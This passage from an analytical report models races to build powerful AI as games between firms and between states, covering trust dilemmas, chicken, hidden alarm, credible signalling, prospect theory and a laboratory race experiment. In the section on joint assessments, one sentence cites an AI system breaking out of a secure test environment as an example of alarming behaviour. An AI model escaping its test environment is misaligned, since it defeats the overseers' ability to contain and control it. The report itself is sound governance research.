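Strictly speaking, the first range is a deadlock, because two firms that are level earn more if both race than if both pace. The middle range is a trust dilemma. In one example from that range, a leader slightly ahead of its rival tries slowing down. If the rival races throughout, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing at once. If the rival catches up and then slows down too, the result is permanent safety.

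That is why the follower races while the leader waits. A firm behind the frontier adds no danger and profits by catching up. The leader accepts a smaller lead because the two firms can then pace themselves together. If the follower also slowed down, the leader would have to wait longer and would be less willing to wait. The arrangement breaks down when safety is far behind, because the leader then loses too much by waiting.

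Secrecy can turn this into a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm keeps the lead it has built in hiding even after its rival responds. The next table, worked out from the model's formulas, keeps v at one half, α at 2 and β at 1, and sets the rate at which firms discount future profits at 3. Times are in the model's own units, so only their proportions matter:

| Hazard (h) | Longest hidden lead time at which pacing survives | How long two level firms can race past the threshold and still prefer to stop |
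|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| 2 | Any | 0.28 |

At a hazard of 0.75, for example, firms can sustain pacing only if a firm's progress is detected within 0.27 units of time. With a longer delay, both firms would still rather pace together than race together, but each would cheat. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay. The last column shows how long the firms can race before a truce stops being worthwhile, because the losses from waiting for safety to catch up exceed the benefits.

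In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that stopping is permanent and ends the danger. They show that a firm keeps going whatever its rival does as long as the proportional gain from further progress exceeds the hazard. As the gain shrinks or the hazard grows, the firm reaches a point where it would stop if its rival did, and the race becomes a trust dilemma.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by that point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will follow. If detection is slow, neither firm ever stops in some equilibria, and disaster is certain. If each firm has too little trust that its rival is rational enough to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Better detection does not always help, because it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has already stopped.

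Both models are about firms, but the speed of safety research and the delay in detecting progress should matter to governments too. Competition between governments may also be closer to zero-sum, with β nearly as large as α. With v at one half, raising β from 1 to 1.9 lowers the minimum hazard at which pacing is possible from 0.5 to 0.05 but leaves the upper limit at 1. Rivals who gain little by advancing together have more reason to want a truce, but they may still fail to reach one.

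The leader's willingness to wait is harder to apply to states. A firm that lets its rival catch up loses some profit, but a government may lose the military advantage it relies on for safety. Neither model includes a victory that permanently shuts the other side out. A state that expects such a victory has much more to gain from a hidden lead, so inspection would need to be faster than it is for these firms.

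### When superintelligence is near or far

The expected date of arrival can move the game in either direction. In the repeated version of the RAND model, Abraham and colleagues suppose that each round ends without artificial general intelligence with probability w. Until it arrives, each country receives an interim return that depends on both countries' choices. Let m be the return when both hold back and f the return to a country that races alone. If countries stick to one strategy throughout, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

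w(m − f) > (1 − w)(g − c),

where g and c are, as before, the average gain from going faster and the shared cost. The left side is what restraint earns while the countries wait, and the right side is what racing gains if the technology arrives.

With g at 2.4 and c at 1, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma if played once. If restraint earns 0.2 more per round than racing alone, mutual restraint holds as long as the chance of the technology arriving in a given round is below 12.5%. Mutual restraint would therefore make sense while the technology is distant and fail when it is close.

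But racing may be more profitable in the meantime, as it is when new models bring in customers. If racing alone earns 0.2 more per round and c is 3, which is high enough for a trust dilemma in a one-shot game, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only when the chance of arrival exceeds 25% a round. States would then race for years for the profit and become willing to stop only when arrival was near.

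Under a grim trigger, both sides race for good after any breach. Suppose g is again 2.4 and c is 1, and the interim returns are 1 if both hold back, 1.5 for a lone racer and 0.5 if both race. Restraint then survives any chance of arrival up to about 44% a round, although cheating brings a short-run gain. RAND holds the chance fixed throughout each game, so these examples compare different games rather than follow one race to its end.

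Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, study the length of the race in a population of developers who copy whoever does best. Careful developers pay for safety, careless ones work s times as fast, and others start carefully and then copy their opponent. A careless developer risks a setback that wipes out its winnings. In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything earned on the way. Setting mutual care at 1, a careless pair each get s(1 − z), where z is the risk of a setback. A careless developer facing a careful one gets twice that, and the careful one gets almost nothing. If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast:

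| Risk of a setback (z) | T | R | P | S | Game | Behaviour that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.40 | 1 | 1.20 | 0 | Deadlock | Careless |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Careless |
| 70% | 0.90 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | Trust dilemma | Careless |
| 90% | 0.30 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | Trust dilemma | Careful |

Care becomes better for everyone once the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s, or 33%, but it spreads only above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. The third row is a trust dilemma in which care fails to spread, because a careful developer loses too much when it meets a careless one. Chicken cannot arise, because a careless developer always has a positive expected payoff, while a careful developer that loses gets nothing.

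In a long race, income along the way matters more than the distant prize, and careful developers usually prevail. Han and colleagues even find cases where developers are too careful, because the risk is low and faster progress would benefit everyone. Strategies don't spread by imitation between two governments as they do in the model's population, but a short race puts the same pressure on governments to be careless. Believing that superintelligence is only a year away could therefore make carelessness more attractive without any change in the technology.

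### What a warning would change

An AI accident that frightened both governments could push them towards either chicken or a trust dilemma, depending on what it taught them. Suppose that two evenly matched states start in a prisoner's dilemma, with W and L at 1 and D at 6:

| What the states learn | p1 | p2 | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 5% | 15% | 0.65 | 0 | −0.90 | −1.25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
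| AI is slightly riskier than they thought | 8% | 18% | 0.44 | 0 | −1.08 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Competition makes developers reckless | 5% | 25% | 0.65 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.25 | Chicken |
| Even a lone developer can lose control | 20% | 30% | −0.40 | 0 | −1.80 | −2.00 | Trust dilemma |

If investigators blamed an accident on a rushed launch, that would suggest the race is a game of chicken, while an accident in a careful project would suggest a trust dilemma. If only one government changed its mind, it might simply become the one that gives way.

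Better safety research could reverse the effect of a warning. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy the most powerful versions they can at every stage if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits. Above 20%, there is one in which the leader waits too, and if the states draw level, they deploy only a safer version. A modest improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to deploy the most powerful versions again. Further improvements would make the race safer.

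These warnings work differently once a race is under way. Tan distinguishes the RAND model, in which countries can still choose whether to start, from a race in which the rival's acceleration is the default. Before a race, a warning that turns the game into a trust dilemma may be enough to prevent one, because both states are already holding back and neither has a reason to start. Once both are racing, the same warning leaves each with a reason to continue until the other stops. A warning that turns the game into chicken could persuade one state to drop out, but both might press on in the hope that the other will.

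Tan's view that warning shots will fail holds if the rival will carry on regardless, but not if it would stop when it saw the other side stop, as the firms in *Racing to Ruin* do. If the rival would stop, a warning could end a race between states that can watch each other closely, as long as it comes before their existing systems are too far ahead of safety for a pause to be worthwhile.

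## What if neither state knows how much the other fears catastrophe?

A government can count its rival's data centres from satellite images, but it cannot tell how much the rival's leaders fear losing control of what they build there. That fear helps determine which game the two states are in, so each state has to guess how strong it is in the other. Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. both leave differing beliefs to future work, though Roussel et al. expect that what each state can learn about the other's beliefs will affect whether a pause is rational.

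A simple model has two types of state. An alarmed state fears catastrophe so much that it would rather hold back alone than have both race (S above P). An unalarmed state races whatever its rival does. Each state knows its own type but can only estimate its rival's, so this is a game of incomplete information. An equilibrium specifies what each type does, such that neither type could do better by changing its choice, given the odds that its rival is alarmed.

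### How an alarmed state decides

In the worked case of chicken, T is 0.45, R is 0, S is −1.45 and P is −2. These are the payoffs for an alarmed state, which thinks a catastrophe would be 10 times as bad as dominance would be good. An unalarmed state might think it would be only 3 times as bad. With the same risks, its payoffs would be 0.80, 0, −1.10 and −0.60, so it does better by racing whatever the other state does.

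As the mixed equilibrium showed, an alarmed state with the chicken payoffs restrains if it puts the chance of the rival racing above 45%.

Suppose that each state has a 20% chance of being unalarmed, in which case it races. If every alarmed state restrained, the chance of meeting a racer would be only 20%, so each alarmed state would want to race. If they all raced, each would want to restrain. An alarmed state is indifferent between racing and restraining when its chance of meeting a racer is 45%. If r is the chance that an alarmed state races, then 0.20 + 0.80r = 0.45, so r is about 31%.

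In the worked trust dilemma, T is −0.30, R is 0, P is −1.80 and S is −2.10. An alarmed state there ranks R above T and P above S, so its fear makes it willing to match restraint but not to restrain alone. It restrains only if it puts the chance of the rival racing below 50%. Different estimates of the rival give these results:

| Chance that a state is unalarmed | Chicken: chance that an alarmed state races | Chicken: chance that both states race | Trust dilemma: can alarmed states restrain? |
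|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 20% | Yes |
| 20% | 31% | 20% | Yes |
| 40% | 8% | 20% | Yes |
| 60% | 0% | 36% | No |

In the last row, an alarmed state expects its rival to race. It gives way in chicken and races in the trust dilemma.

In the chicken columns, the chance that both states race stays at 20% as long as fewer than 45% of states are unalarmed, because alarmed states offset the unalarmed ones by racing less often. Persuading the remaining unalarmed states of the danger would therefore not make mutual racing any less likely. In the trust dilemma, each state persuaded makes restraint safer, although mutual racing also remains an equilibrium.

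The 31% need not mean that leaders choose at random. In Baliga and Sjöström's 2012 model, each government has a private cost of acting aggressively, which could include its fear of catastrophe. The worked case of chicken fits their formulas if this cost is 2. Suppose instead that the cost is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 3. In the only equilibrium, a government races if its cost is below about 1.97. A government with a cost of 1.9 always races and one with a cost of 2 never does, but a rival that doesn't know the cost faces a 48% chance that the government will race.

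### How a small doubt can spread

In a trust dilemma with only two types of government, restraint is still possible despite a 20% chance that the rival is unalarmed. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that a far smaller doubt can ruin the prospects for restraint when governments differ by degrees. The paper built on a 1997 model by Andrew Kydd, in which "greedy" states want war and "security seekers" want peace. If greedy states are rare enough in that model, security seekers have no reason to arm.

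In the 2004 model, two governments each decide whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming but not the other's, and at nearly every possible cost, a government would most like neither side to arm. Suppose a government loses 10 if only the other arms and gains 0.08, before the cost of the weapons, if only it arms. Each government's cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8.

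One government in a hundred has a cost below 0.08 and arms whatever happens. A government with a cost of 0.15 would prefer peace, but a 1% chance of losing 10 makes it arm too. That raises the chance of meeting an armed rival to 2.2%, which leads governments with costs of up to 0.30 to arm. The chance climbs to 4%, 6%, 8% and 11%, and reaches 100% after fourteen rounds of this reasoning. Every government arms, although 99 in 100 would rather that nobody did.

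The spread continues only if there is always another government slightly more reluctant than the last. It stops if governments with little reluctance are rare enough, or if a wide gap separates them from the rest, as with the two types above. With AI, the danger is greatest if rivals can't rule out any level of alarm, from none to extreme. It is smaller if even the least worried leaders who might plausibly hold power fear a catastrophe a good deal.

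The spread also cannot start if one player's preferences are common knowledge, as Baliga and Sjöström show. In the example, there is a 98% chance that a government's cost is above about 0.18. If such a cost were public, there would be an equilibrium in which that government restrained itself and so did 99% of its possible rivals. In a trust dilemma, one government proving that it fears catastrophe may therefore be enough to secure restraint, even if the other's beliefs remain hidden.

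### Whether to hide alarm

In chicken, an alarmed state has good reason to pretend it is unalarmed, because proof of its alarm would help its rival. Suppose again that each state has a 20% chance of being unalarmed. In the equilibrium above, an alarmed state gets about −0.65 on average. If it could convince its rival that it would race regardless, an alarmed rival would give way, and the state's average payoff from racing would rise to −0.04. If the rival became sure that the state would restrain itself, the state's payoff would fall to −1.45.

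The incentive reverses in the trust dilemma. An alarmed rival that thinks a state is probably unalarmed will race, and both end up with a payoff of −1.80. If the state can show that it is alarmed and will hold back, the rival can hold back too, and both get 0.

The same incentives affect how a government views protest at home. In Baliga and Sjöström's 2012 model of chicken, a pacifist makes every type of government in his own country worse off and every type of rival better off, so his government would ban peace rallies if it could. By the same logic, a government playing chicken has a motive to silence its own scientists when they warn about superintelligence, while a government in a trust dilemma should want its rival to hear those warnings.

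A government may not know how its rival will respond. Baliga and Sjöström point out that during the Cold War people disagreed about whether toughness would make the Soviet Union back down or become more aggressive. Suppose an alarmed state with the chicken payoffs knows its rival is alarmed too, but not whether the rival would exploit restraint or match it. If the state shows its alarm and restrains, it gets −1.45 from an exploiter and 0 from a matcher. If it poses as a racer and then restrains, it gets 0 from an exploiter, which backs down, and −1.45 from a matcher, which races. When the odds are even, posing as a racer and then racing does slightly worse than posing and then restraining. The state should show its alarm if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to match restraint.

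### When talk is credible

A state's word alone proves little about how much it fears catastrophe, because it wants its rival to hold back whether the game is chicken or a prisoner's dilemma. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so", and Amodei agreed. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange because it suggests that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But a firm that planned to keep going would also benefit if its competitors believed it was ready to pause.

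Baliga and Sjöström (2004) nevertheless show how talk alone can work in a trust dilemma. They divide governments into three groups. Normal governments don't want to arm, very tough ones will probably arm whatever they hear, and fairly tough ones want to do whatever the other side does. Before deciding, each government declares itself a dove or a hawk. In the equilibrium, normal and very tough governments say "dove", while fairly tough ones say "hawk". If both say "hawk", neither arms, because each has learned that the other is willing to hold back. If both say "dove", only the very tough arm. If the messages differ, both arm.

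Fairly tough governments accept a reputation for hostility because they care most about knowing what the other side will do. Once they declare themselves, the remaining governments are either less tough or tougher, and this gap stops doubt from spreading. If the governments that always arm are rare enough, the probability of an arms race falls from one to almost zero. Real governments would find this equilibrium hard to follow, however, since both would have to treat an exchange of hostile statements as grounds for peace.

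The more useful lesson for AI is that the most dangerous government would make the friendliest statements. Baliga and Sjöström illustrate this with two British approaches to Germany. In 1912, Britain sincerely sought a pause in building battleships, and Germany refused. In 1935, Hitler agreed to limit his fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, but he did not intend to keep the agreement. A state that declared its fear of superintelligence could be sincere, like Britain in 1912, or buying time, like Germany in 1935.

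Talk can reveal less in chicken than in an arms race. In *Pre-play Communication in Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Fey, Kim and Rothenberg (2007) studied two players who each have private information and can talk before choosing how much effort to make. When one player's effort makes the other want to do more, as in an arms race, the players can sometimes reveal all their private information. When it makes the other want to do less, as in chicken, and effort can't fall below zero, full disclosure is impossible and talk may convey nothing. Effort can't fall below zero in AI either, since the slowest a state can go is to stop developing it.

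A state can also make a sacrifice to show that its stated alarm is real. In the trust dilemma, suppose that an alarmed rival will restrain itself only if it is sure that the state is alarmed too. An alarmed state gains 1.80 by convincing the rival, because both then restrain themselves instead of racing. An unalarmed state, with a D of 3, gains 1.05 by fooling the rival and then racing alone. A sacrifice worth between 1.05 and 1.80 therefore proves alarm, because only an alarmed state would make it. But even the smallest such sacrifice is larger than the value of dominating the rival, which is 1.

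A state would give up less by agreeing to a penalty for breaking its promise, since an honest state would never incur it. Political scientists call this tying hands. If racing after promising restraint would lower a state's payoff by more than 0.60, even an unalarmed state would keep its promise as long as its rival held back. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could tie its hands to assure rivals that it would not threaten their survival if it gained powerful AI. The paper describes two difficulties that would also affect a state trying to prove its alarm.

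A penalty for breaking a promise may look severe today but mean little to a state with superintelligence, so an aggressive government could feign restraint until it had the advantage and then break its word. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain.

The other is that a government's intentions may change, because leaders change their minds or leave office. Suppose a state proves it is alarmed, but there is a 30% chance its next government will be unalarmed and race. In the worked trust dilemma, its rival can still restrain itself, because it can tolerate up to a 50% chance that the state will race. If a catastrophe were 10 times as bad as dominance is good, instead of 12 times, that limit would be 20% and the rival would race. Patell and Guest note that rivals who are already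 unsure whether the United States is a threat need less reassurance, and that the reassurance may need to last only until they catch up.

In chicken, a state can't prove it is unalarmed by making a sacrifice, because an alarmed state gains more from being thought unalarmed. Suppose an alarmed rival gives way to a state it thinks is unalarmed and races against one it thinks is alarmed. An alarmed state gains 1.90 by passing as unalarmed, because it races alone instead of restraining alone. A state that really is unalarmed gains only 1.40 from being recognised as such, because it would have raced anyway. An alarmed state would therefore match any sacrifice an unalarmed one was willing to make.

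Danger is the exception because it hurts an alarmed state more. Suppose a state publicly cut its own precautions, raising the risk from its own race. Each extra percentage point of risk would lower an alarmed state's payoff by 0.11 and an unalarmed state's by 0.04. Only an unalarmed state would accept an increase of between about 17 and 35 points. To prove that it didn't fear a catastrophe, a state would have to raise the risk of catastrophe when it alone races from 5% to at least 22%.

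Feigning indifference to catastrophe could also backfire. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models crises in which a threatened state can back down or stand firm, but may also build arms, realign its alliances or strike first if it comes to see the other state as hostile. In the model, even statements that carry no direct penalty can change what adversaries believe about each other's intentions. If a state persuaded its rival that it would never slow down, the rival might sabotage its data centres instead of giving way.

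### What joint assessments would reveal

A joint risk assessment could persuade an unalarmed government that superintelligence is dangerous, and could also reveal how alarmed each government already was. In chicken, if persuasion cut the share of unalarmed states from 60% to 20%, the chance that both race would fall from 36% to 20%. But a government that revealed its alarm without learning how alarmed the other was would invite the other to race. Even if each learned that the other was alarmed, both could still race 20% of the time, as in the table's first row.

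An alarmed state in chicken may therefore want to share its evidence while hiding its fear. If it is certain that its rival is unalarmed, it restrains alone and gets −1.45. If its evidence then alarms the rival, its expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium rises to −0.65, even if the rival learns that the first state is alarmed too. By the same calculation, sharing helps whenever the rival is more than 45% likely to be unalarmed. Below 45%, sharing doesn't help and could embolden the rival.

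Abraham and colleagues recommend ways for the United States and China to share information and establish common knowledge of the risks. This advice suits their model, which covers only the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma. A game of chicken would require a different design, in which independent scientists publish the evidence and neither government has to disclose its own estimate. That design would also work in a trust dilemma if each government could then show that it accepted the findings.

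These incentives also make public statements hard to interpret. A government in a game of chicken may dismiss warnings of catastrophe that it privately believes, while an unalarmed government facing a trust dilemma may endorse them. A government's spending and what it lets inspectors see are better evidence of how alarmed it is.

Shared evaluations, in which both sides test AI systems together, would reveal capabilities as well as dangers. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race to deploy a dangerous military technology in which states are unsure about capabilities, not about each other's fears. In the model, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close compete harder. Races in which a small lead is nearly decisive are usually more dangerous.

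Joint tests therefore carry the same danger as inspections that reveal a close race. States would find it hard to share only the alarming findings, because a system's most frightening behaviour, such as breaking out of a secure test environment, also shows how capable it is. The tests would be safest early, or when one side's lead was already obvious to both.

Faster monitoring has mixed effects too, because it can tempt each firm in *Racing to Ruin* to wait for the other to stop first. The effect depends on how strongly each firm suspects that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops, much like an unalarmed state. When suspicion is low, two rational firms almost always stop. When it is intermediate, both immediate stopping and a race to disaster are equilibria. At that level, somewhat faster monitoring can make early stopping impossible, and much faster monitoring makes it possible again.

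### When nobody knows where the danger starts

The two governments may also share uncertainty about how far they can go before a catastrophe happens. Suppose it happens once their combined effort passes some threshold, and each racer adds one unit of effort. The one-racer risk is then the probability that the threshold is below one unit, and the added risk from a second racer is the probability that it lies between one and two.

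If both knew for certain that it lay between one and two, a lone racer would be safe and two racers would be doomed, as in the story of the two drivers. Uncertainty spreads the probability over other possibilities and can shrink the added risk. With W and L at 1 and D at 10:

| Threshold is below one racer | Between one and two | Above two | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
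| 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | −10.00 | −1.00 | Chicken |
| 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.45 | 0 | −2.00 | −1.45 | Chicken |
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.45 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.45 | Prisoner's dilemma |

In the last row, a state whose rival is racing can reason that its own entry will probably make no difference, because the threshold is likely to be out of reach even if both race. So a state that agrees a dangerous threshold exists will give way only if it also thinks its own entry is likely to push the race past that threshold.

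Whether the race is chicken also depends on whose technology counts towards the threshold. The model in *Racing to Ruin* works as if disaster strikes when the leading firm's technology crosses an unknown level. A firm that stays just behind the leader therefore adds no danger, which rules out chicken. Two governments could both fear an unknown threshold and still disagree about whether a trailing project brings it closer.

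## Does fear of falling behind make states accept more risk?

So far, this report has assumed that each state weights every outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the better average. People in experiments often choose differently, and leaders may too. A common argument is that fear of falling behind makes leaders gamble. A state that lets its rival race alone accepts an almost certain loss of position, and a frightened government might prefer to race in the hope of avoiding that loss. If so, a game of chicken turns into a prisoner's dilemma, because leaders rank both states racing (P) above letting the rival race alone (S), even when S has the better average.

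The argument here is that people treat losses differently from gains, whatever their size. Fear of falling behind is therefore different from a large L, the loss from being dominated. However large a government thinks L is, it can still weigh it calmly against the risk of catastrophe.

### How people treat losses

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the best-known account of why people take risks to avoid losses. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they have or expected to have. A loss weighs about twice as much as an equal gain, which is called loss aversion. Each further unit of gain or loss also matters less than the one before. Losing $4,000 is therefore less than twice as painful as losing $2,000, so an even chance of losing $4,000 is more appealing than a sure loss of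 $2,000.

*Prospect Theory in International Relations* repeats an example that the political scientist Jack Levy used in 1992. When people were offered a certain $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000, 80% took the certain money. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred the gamble. Both majorities chose the option that was worse on average, since the gamble had an average gain of $3,200 in the first case and an average loss of $3,200 in the second.

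But people don't gamble on every loss. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure amounts, and found that they took risks when a loss was likely and avoided them when it was unlikely. To escape a 95% chance of losing $100, the median student would accept a sure loss of up to $84, which is less than the average loss of $95. To escape a 5% chance, the median was $8, which is more than the average loss of $5. At a 25% chance, it was $23.50, close to the average loss of $25.

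The 1992 paper fitted formulas to these choices. With the median estimates, a gain of size x is worth x^0.88, and a loss of size x is worth −2.25 × x^0.88. A probability p counts as

p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c),

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. This function exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks moderate and large ones. It applies to the chance of doing at least that badly, or at least that well. If there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 40% chance of domination, catastrophe gets the weight of 20%, and domination gets the weight of 60% minus the weight of 20%.

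### Giving way or gambling

Return to the case in which p1 is 5%, p2 is 20%, and W and L are both 1. By expected value, a state there gives way to a racing rival once D exceeds about 6.3. Prospect theory changes the weight of each outcome:

| Outcome | Holding back: probability | Weight | Racing too: probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 5% | 11% | 20% | 26% |
| The rival dominates | 95% | 89% | 40% | 26% |
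| The state dominates | 0% | 0% | 40% | 37% |

If mutual restraint is the reference point, the two payoffs become

S = −2.25 × (0.111 × D^0.88 + 0.889)
P = −2.25 × (0.257 × D^0.88 + 0.261) + 0.370.

S overtakes P when D exceeds about 6.9. Fear of a near-certain loss therefore turns chicken into a prisoner's dilemma only if D is between 6.3 and 6.9. Adding the parts of the theory one at a time shows why the effect is so small:

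| Departure from expected value | D above which the state gives way |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3 |
| Loss aversion only | 4.9 |
| Shrinking impact of larger losses only | 8.1 |
| Distorted probabilities only | 6.9 |
| All three | 6.9 |

Loss aversion makes the state more willing to give way. It weighs losses more than twice as heavily as gains, so the chance of winning adds less than half as much to the appeal of racing. The state is willing to gamble mainly because each additional loss hurts less, so a catastrophe 10 times as bad as domination feels only 7.6 times as bad. These two effects roughly cancel.

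The result depends on the risks. If a lone racer created no danger, as in the story of the two drivers, the threshold would fall from 5 to about 4.2, even though holding back would bring a certain loss and the usual argument should be at its strongest. The threshold falls because the 20% chance of catastrophe now counts as 26%, and holding back carries no risk of catastrophe to offset the increase. The argument works better when racing is very dangerous. If one racer creates a 10% risk and two create a 50% risk, joining the race adds 40 percentage points of risk that feel like 28, and the threshold rises from 2.25 to about 3.2.

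### What the state thinks it already has

The same formulas affect the choice between T and R much more. By expected value, racing alone beats mutual restraint until D reaches 19. But a state that regards mutual restraint as normal would be trading safety for a gamble. The formulas treat its 95% chance of dominance as only 79% and its 5% chance of catastrophe as 11%, then more than double the weight of the catastrophe because it is a loss. Racing alone stops being attractive when D reaches about 3.7. Such a state would be in a trust dilemma when D is between 3.7 and 6.9, and in harmony above that. Chicken disappears, but the states become more restrained, which is the opposite of what the common argument predicts.

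Everything changes if the state expects to win. With dominance as its reference point, a truce feels like a certain loss of 1 and domination by the rival like a loss of 2. Racing becomes the only way to avoid a loss altogether. The next table keeps the risks the same and measures D from mutual restraint throughout:

| What the state treats as normal | It prefers a truce to racing alone when D exceeds | It prefers giving way to mutual racing when D exceeds | Game at D = 8 |
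|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (expected value) | 19 | 6.3 | Chicken |
| Mutual restraint | 3.7 | 6.9 | Harmony |
| Dominating its rival | 11.1 | 9.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Being dominated | 3.0 | 3.3 | Harmony |

At a D of 8, a government with fixed beliefs about the risks and stakes could be in any of three games, depending on what it has come to expect. Only a government that expects to win behaves as the common argument says. It would race against a racing rival at values of D between 6.3 and 9.5, where a government maximizing expected value would give way. A government resigned to second place would give way at a D of just over 3.

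Fear of falling behind is therefore most dangerous in a state that already thinks of a future lead as its own. Two rivals could both do this, if the one ahead expects to keep its lead and the other expects to close the gap. Any truce then disappoints at least one of them. Officials could make the same truce look like a loss by describing it as giving up a lead, or like a safe position by describing it as keeping what both sides have. It is hard to predict which description will prevail because, as Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge, there is no formal theory of framing.

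### From students to governments

*The Political Implications of Loss Aversion* (Jervis, 1992) applied loss aversion to world politics. If losses hurt more than gains please, states should run greater risks to keep something than to acquire it. In the table's example, breaking a truce to win dominance appeals to a state up to a D of 3.7 if it sees dominance as a gain, and up to 11.1 if it thinks dominance is already its due.

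Farnham, Levy and colleagues reprinted Jervis's article in *The impact of prospect theory on international relations theory*, alongside chapters on Roosevelt during the Munich crisis and Soviet policy towards Syria in 1966 and 1967. In *Risk-taking in international politics*, McDermott (1998) applied prospect theory to four cases in American foreign policy, including the dangerous and unsuccessful mission that President Carter approved in 1980 to rescue the American hostages in Tehran. In McDermott's account of the theory, leaders who face losses are more likely to take risks than those who do not.

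These cases fit prospect theory, but a simpler explanation is hard to rule out. A leader in a bad position often has less to lose, so a gamble may be the best choice by ordinary calculation. To show that fear of loss made the difference, a historian would need to know what the leader regarded as normal at the time. Records seldom show this, and inferring it from the risk the leader took makes the explanation circular.

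*Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining* addresses this problem by putting Tversky and Kahneman's value function into Fearon's model of bargaining and analysing four possible types of reference point. Such formal analyses are rare, according to the paper. Without them, an analyst can explain almost any choice by picking a suitable reference point afterwards, and the table above would allow this for any of its three games.

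Prospect theory also describes individuals, whereas a government's decision passes through advisers, ministries and sometimes a legislature. Discussion could correct one leader's fear or make the whole group more afraid. *The Prospects for Prospect Theory* (Boettcher, 2004) reports three experiments designed to clarify the theory's advantages and limits for international relations, but the participants were undergraduates.

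*Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve* offers better evidence on governments. It examined 100 disputes that the United States began under Section 301, the law that lets it retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices, and found that American policymakers were more resolute when trying to avoid losses than when seeking new gains. This supports loss aversion in a real government, but it doesn't show that the same officials would accept a higher risk of disaster, because far less is at stake in a trade dispute.

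The hardest problem in applying these experiments to states is the difference in stakes. The students in the 1992 study considered gambles of up to $400 and were paid a flat $25 whatever they chose. The same pattern had appeared among experienced oil executives considering large hypothetical sums, so it isn't peculiar to students. But no experiment can offer people a gamble on human extinction. Taken literally, the formula implies that a catastrophe 100 times as bad as domination feels only 58 times as bad. Leaders might really become numb to harm on that scale, or they might treat extinction as something no prize can offset, and the formula can't be used to determine which.

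The fitted curve works reasonably well between 5% and 95%, but below that, according to Tversky and Kahneman, people may either greatly exaggerate a probability or ignore it. A government that thought racing alone carried a 1% risk could therefore be far more cautious than it would be if it maximized expected value, or it could act as if the risk were zero.

### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested fear of falling behind more directly by having people play a race for money. The experimenters recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the study, and put them in pairs. Each person ran a company and chose between safe and unsafe development each round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance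 of being the last.

Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But the winner could lose everything earned in the race to a setback. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe choices multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk.

For players who stick to one choice throughout, the average totals over the whole race are:

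| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Unsafe choices after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Trust dilemma | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Trust dilemma | 56% |

Participants responded weakly to these large differences. The experimenters found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups, the comparison they had planned in advance. The 10% group, added later, chose the unsafe option somewhat more often than either of the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. In the 90% group, two reckless players earned about a ninth of what two careful ones did, yet more than half of the choices were still unsafe.

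The opponent's previous choice mattered more. Among players who had chosen safely in the last round, the odds of now choosing unsafely were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had chosen unsafely. This is the matching behaviour of a trust dilemma. However, the ratio was only about 1.3 in the regression that the experimenters had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, and that result could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

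The finding in the paper's title is less certain than it sounds. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, each step that a player was behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.34. That estimate is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis ignores players' first choices. When a player had just chosen unsafely and the opponent safely, the estimated effect was reversed, with players further ahead more likely to take another risk. If the analysis does not separate rounds by what the players chose in the previous one, position has no clear effect. The experimenters describe these analyses as exploratory because they turned to them after their original hypotheses had failed.

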